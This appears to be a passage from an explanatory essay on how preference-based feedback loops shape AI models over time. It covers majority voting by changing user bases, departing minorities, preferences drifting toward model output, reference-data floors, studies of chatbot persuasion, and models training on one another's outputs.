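The first version consults the simulated judge whenever it selects an answer, which a developer could hardly afford to do with human judges. The second version is realistic, but its advantage over standard training is small, and nearly half of the comparisons between them were ties. The paper reports a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test would give a value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also measures only which model answered better, not whether the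 standard model had collapsed.

### When today's vote decides who votes tomorrow

A new version of a model can attract new users, whose feedback then shapes later versions. Economists have studied a similar problem in organisations whose members vote on whom to admit. *Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 2015) gives the European Union, trade unions and partnerships as examples. A majority may want to expand once and then stop, but the enlarged membership may vote to expand again.

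Suppose a specialist chatbot has three users, who vote on each release by majority. A plainer version would attract two more users, and a basic version another two. The table shows how much each version is worth per round to the first five. The last two like the basic version best.

| User | Technical version (users 1–3) | Plain version (users 1–5) | Basic version (users 1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
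| 2 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

All three original users prefer the plain version to the technical one. But if they adopt it, users 3, 4 and 5 will then outvote users 1 and 2 and move to the basic version, which will keep its majority. Over ten rounds, user 2 would get 8 points from one round of the plain version and 1 point from each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 17, compared with 60 if the technical version stayed. User 1 would lose even more. If the original users look ahead, they will therefore reject the plain version by two votes to one, even though all three prefer it.

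Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, find this pattern in a much broader class of collective decisions. People often resist changes that would increase efficiency because they fear the further changes that would follow. An arrangement can also be stable only because the alternatives many people prefer are unstable. In the example, the technical version survives because the plain version wouldn't last. If the developer could credibly promise to keep the plain version, the original users would all vote for it.

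Roberts proves that even though the electorate changes, the club either only grows or only shrinks until it stops, so its size never cycles. At every size, some choice survives all majority votes, and a member of middle seniority would make that choice. McKelvey's majority paths could lead anywhere because they ran through several dimensions. Roberts's members differ along only one, with those who join later always wanting a larger club more strongly. A chatbot whose users disagree about both warmth and length would not meet this condition of a single dimension.

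The result also holds only if voters look ahead, which people comparing two answers have little reason or opportunity to do. In the example, short-sighted users would unanimously adopt the plain version and end up with the basic one a round later. Asking current users whether they like the next version would not reveal this danger, so the developer would also have to predict who that version will attract and what those people will want.

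### Users who leave

Roberts assumes that everyone always wants to belong to the club, so the model doesn't cover people who leave. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues analysed departures in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), using speech recognition for non-native speakers as an example. A system trained to minimise its average error serves a small group badly. Some of that group's members stop using it, so the group counts for even less in the next round of training. Even a system that is fair at first can become unfair in this way. They proposed training for the worst-served groups instead of the average user, without needing to know who belongs to which group.

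To see how strong the effect can be, suppose 60 percent of users want answer A and 40 percent want B. In each round, users stay with probability 0.9 if they get the answer they want and 0.7 if they don't. Newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size, so they don't change the groups' shares.

| How the model divides its answers | B supporters' share of users after ten rounds |
|---|---|
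| Always A | 5% |
| In proportion to current users | 22% |
| Always 60% A and 40% B | 29% |
| Half A and half B | 40% |

Proportional influence protected a permanent minority when the groups stayed the same size, but it does not protect one here. The minority gets the wrong answer more often than the majority does, so it shrinks, and its share of the answers shrinks with it. After 20 rounds, it makes up 4 percent of users. Fixing each group's weight at the start slows the decline, but only serving both groups equally stops it.

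A developer who tracks satisfaction among current users might not notice anything wrong. If the model always gives A, the share of users who get what they want rises from 60 percent to 95 percent in ten rounds, although its answers haven't changed. To detect the loss, the developer would have to ask people who had left, or compare current users with the original ones.

### Preferences that follow the model

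Those who stay may also change their minds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* adds this possibility to the curation process described earlier. An output's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as tone or topic, and the weights, which represent people's preferences, can now change. Each round makes two updates:

next model = (1 − c) · reference data + c · selected outputs

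next preference = (1 − v) · old preference + v · average features of the next model's outputs

Here c is the share of training data that people selected, and v is how fast preferences drift towards the model's output.

In one example, a model chooses between two answers, A and B, that have no features in common, with very large pools and no reference data. The model starts by giving A 90 percent of the time, but people slightly prefer B, with a reward gap of 0.1. If preferences never changed, B would gain a little in every round and overtake A after 22 rounds. If preferences drift by 10 percent per round, A's share dips to 89 percent, but A's early lead shifts people to preferring A after two rounds, and after ten rounds the model gives A 99 percent of the time.

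The paper calls this winner lock-in. Without reference data, any output can be the final winner, because people eventually come to prefer it if the model produces nothing else. The theorem on lock-in covers only outputs that are already far ahead. In the two-answer case, the leader must have more than 87.5 percent of the model's output, and people's preferences must match it closely. The example shows that lock-in can also happen when people start out preferring something else.

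Enough reference data leads to a single outcome from any starting point, but how much is enough is much less clear. With choices as consistent as those in the example, the paper's theorem guarantees a single outcome only if selected outputs make up less than about 0.3 percent of the training data. Solving the two-answer case directly, with reference data split evenly between A and B, shows that selected outputs can make up as much as two thirds of the data and still lead to a single outcome. If they make up 90 percent, the outcome depends on which answer gets ahead early, and that answer settles at about 91 percent.

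The experiments also suggest that the theorem is far too strict. They used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and ran for 20 rounds. Without reference data, a simulated audience that initially preferred airplanes ended up with more than 95 percent airplanes, and one that initially preferred cats ended up with mostly cats. With 90 percent reference data, all ten classes stayed close to equal shares whichever class the audience initially preferred. For choices as sharp as those in the experiment, the theorem would have allowed only about one selected image in ten billion.

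These runs are a weak test of changing preferences. The audience's preferences moved by only 1 percent per round, so at least four fifths of the original taste remained after 20 rounds. An audience with a fixed taste for airplanes would also have filled the model's output with airplanes, as Ferbach and colleagues had already found. The paper reports that varying the speed of drift did not prevent lock-in, but a stronger test would start with an audience that disliked the leading class.

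### Who chooses the reference data?

In this model, the single stable outcome does not depend on what people originally wanted. People's preferences end up matching the average output, which depends on the reference data and their share. Whoever chooses the reference data therefore also chooses what people in the model will eventually like. For example, if the reference data are split evenly between A and B, people who initially preferred A end up indifferent.

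The paper uses this to show how a developer can choose the reference data so that certain kinds of output never fall below a minimum share, at the lowest possible cost. For example, if a third of each round's training data is reference data, and about a quarter of that third shows frogs, then frogs make up at least 8 percent of the training data no matter what people select.

The goal in the test was to keep each of four expensive classes at 8 percent or more. The table shows the results after 20 rounds.

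| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| All ten classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The chosen mix met the goal and cost about a third less than the more expensive equal mix. A developer could set a similar floor to protect a minority's preferred answer, and it would hold even if the minority shrank or changed its mind. Alternating aggregation, by contrast, protects an answer only while enough people still choose it. With a floor, however, the developer rather than the users decides which answers to protect.

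### How far do people's opinions drift?

This model assumes the drift. To support that assumption, the paper cites research showing that AI assistance changes the tone and meaning of what people write, and that biased writing assistants can shift users' opinions. But the best direct test so far of slow influence through an everyday chatbot found very little influence.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for eight weeks, after four weeks to get used to it. For some participants, the chatbot argued against their existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

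| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Estimated change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, 40 percent of the participants it was supposed to persuade never had a conversation in which it mentioned the subject. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it would average only about 0.057 standard deviations among them. A passing remark in two or three conversations seems to persuade people much less than a discussion devoted to the subject.

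The large effect of an open conversation fits other evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. But people have to enter such a conversation first, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up in ordinary use.

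Lock-in depends more on whether small changes add up than on how large each one is. The covert effect was about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If the chatbot typically argued for a position two or three points away, people moved roughly 2 percent of the distance in eight weeks. In the two-answer example, even a drift of 2 percent per round reverses people's preference after seven rounds, and A still wins. With eight-week rounds, this would take a little over a year.

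That calculation holds only if people keep moving at the same rate. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week and found no clear sign that the effect was growing, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out slow growth.

Some evidence also goes against the self-reinforcing part of lock-in, which requires people to grow more attached to an answer as they see more of it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preprint, reports conversations in which an AI system tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI system made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but its attempts to strengthen their views had no detectable effect.

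Political views may be a poor guide to how other preferences change, though. People have reasons to defend their views on basic income that don't apply to their views on bullet points in answers. They also encounter a model's tone and format in every conversation, whereas basic income came up in only a few. Preferences about style, which make up a good part of what feedback teaches a model, could therefore drift much faster than the experiment suggests.

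### When models train on each other's outputs

A developer that keeps its own process stable can still pick up changes from other models, because the web now contains many models' outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs, some of which people have selected. They prove that both models converge if each round contains enough real data, using an argument similar to the one for performative stability.

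When a model trains only on its own outputs, using more selected data brings it closer to what its users want. But when there are two models, one developer's use of more selected data can move its model further from what its users want.

Suppose the users of a text model want friendlier answers. The examples they select are friendlier but also less detailed. A second model learns from the first and supplies part of its next training data. Terse text leads the second model to write in a colder tone, and some of the terseness comes back too. Measure both traits relative to a system without selection, and let each round work as follows:

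friendliness = 1 + ½ · previous detail

detail = −1 + ¾ · previous detail

Friendliness is 1 after the first round, 0.5 after the second and 0.125 after the third. It falls below zero in the fourth and eventually settles at −1. The users chose friendlier examples every time, yet the model ended up less friendly than if they had chosen nothing. A developer who checked only the first three rounds would have concluded that the selection was working.

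Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model. With their numbers, the feedback between the models is so strong that repeated retraining would move away from the stable point. The example above converges and still has the same reversal, so the reversal doesn't depend on this failure to converge.

They also tested it with two image generators, one for users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool colours. Raising the share of selected images in the warm model's training data from 50 to 60 percent made its pictures more appealing to its own users when no more than 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the cool model. When the cool model supplied more than that, the same increase made the warm model's pictures less appealing to those users.

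This result is less paradoxical than the friendliness example because the added images came from both models in the same proportions as before. The warm model was therefore trained on more images from the other model, which tended to produce the opposite kind. A developer could avoid much of the problem by recording where its selected data comes from, but outputs collected from the web often have no such record.

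Ordinary tests can miss these influences. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one small language model to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, and each learned only from the other's data. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, while their scores on each other's kind of text improved. A developer who tested either model only on its intended task would have seen almost no sign that it had absorbed something from the other.
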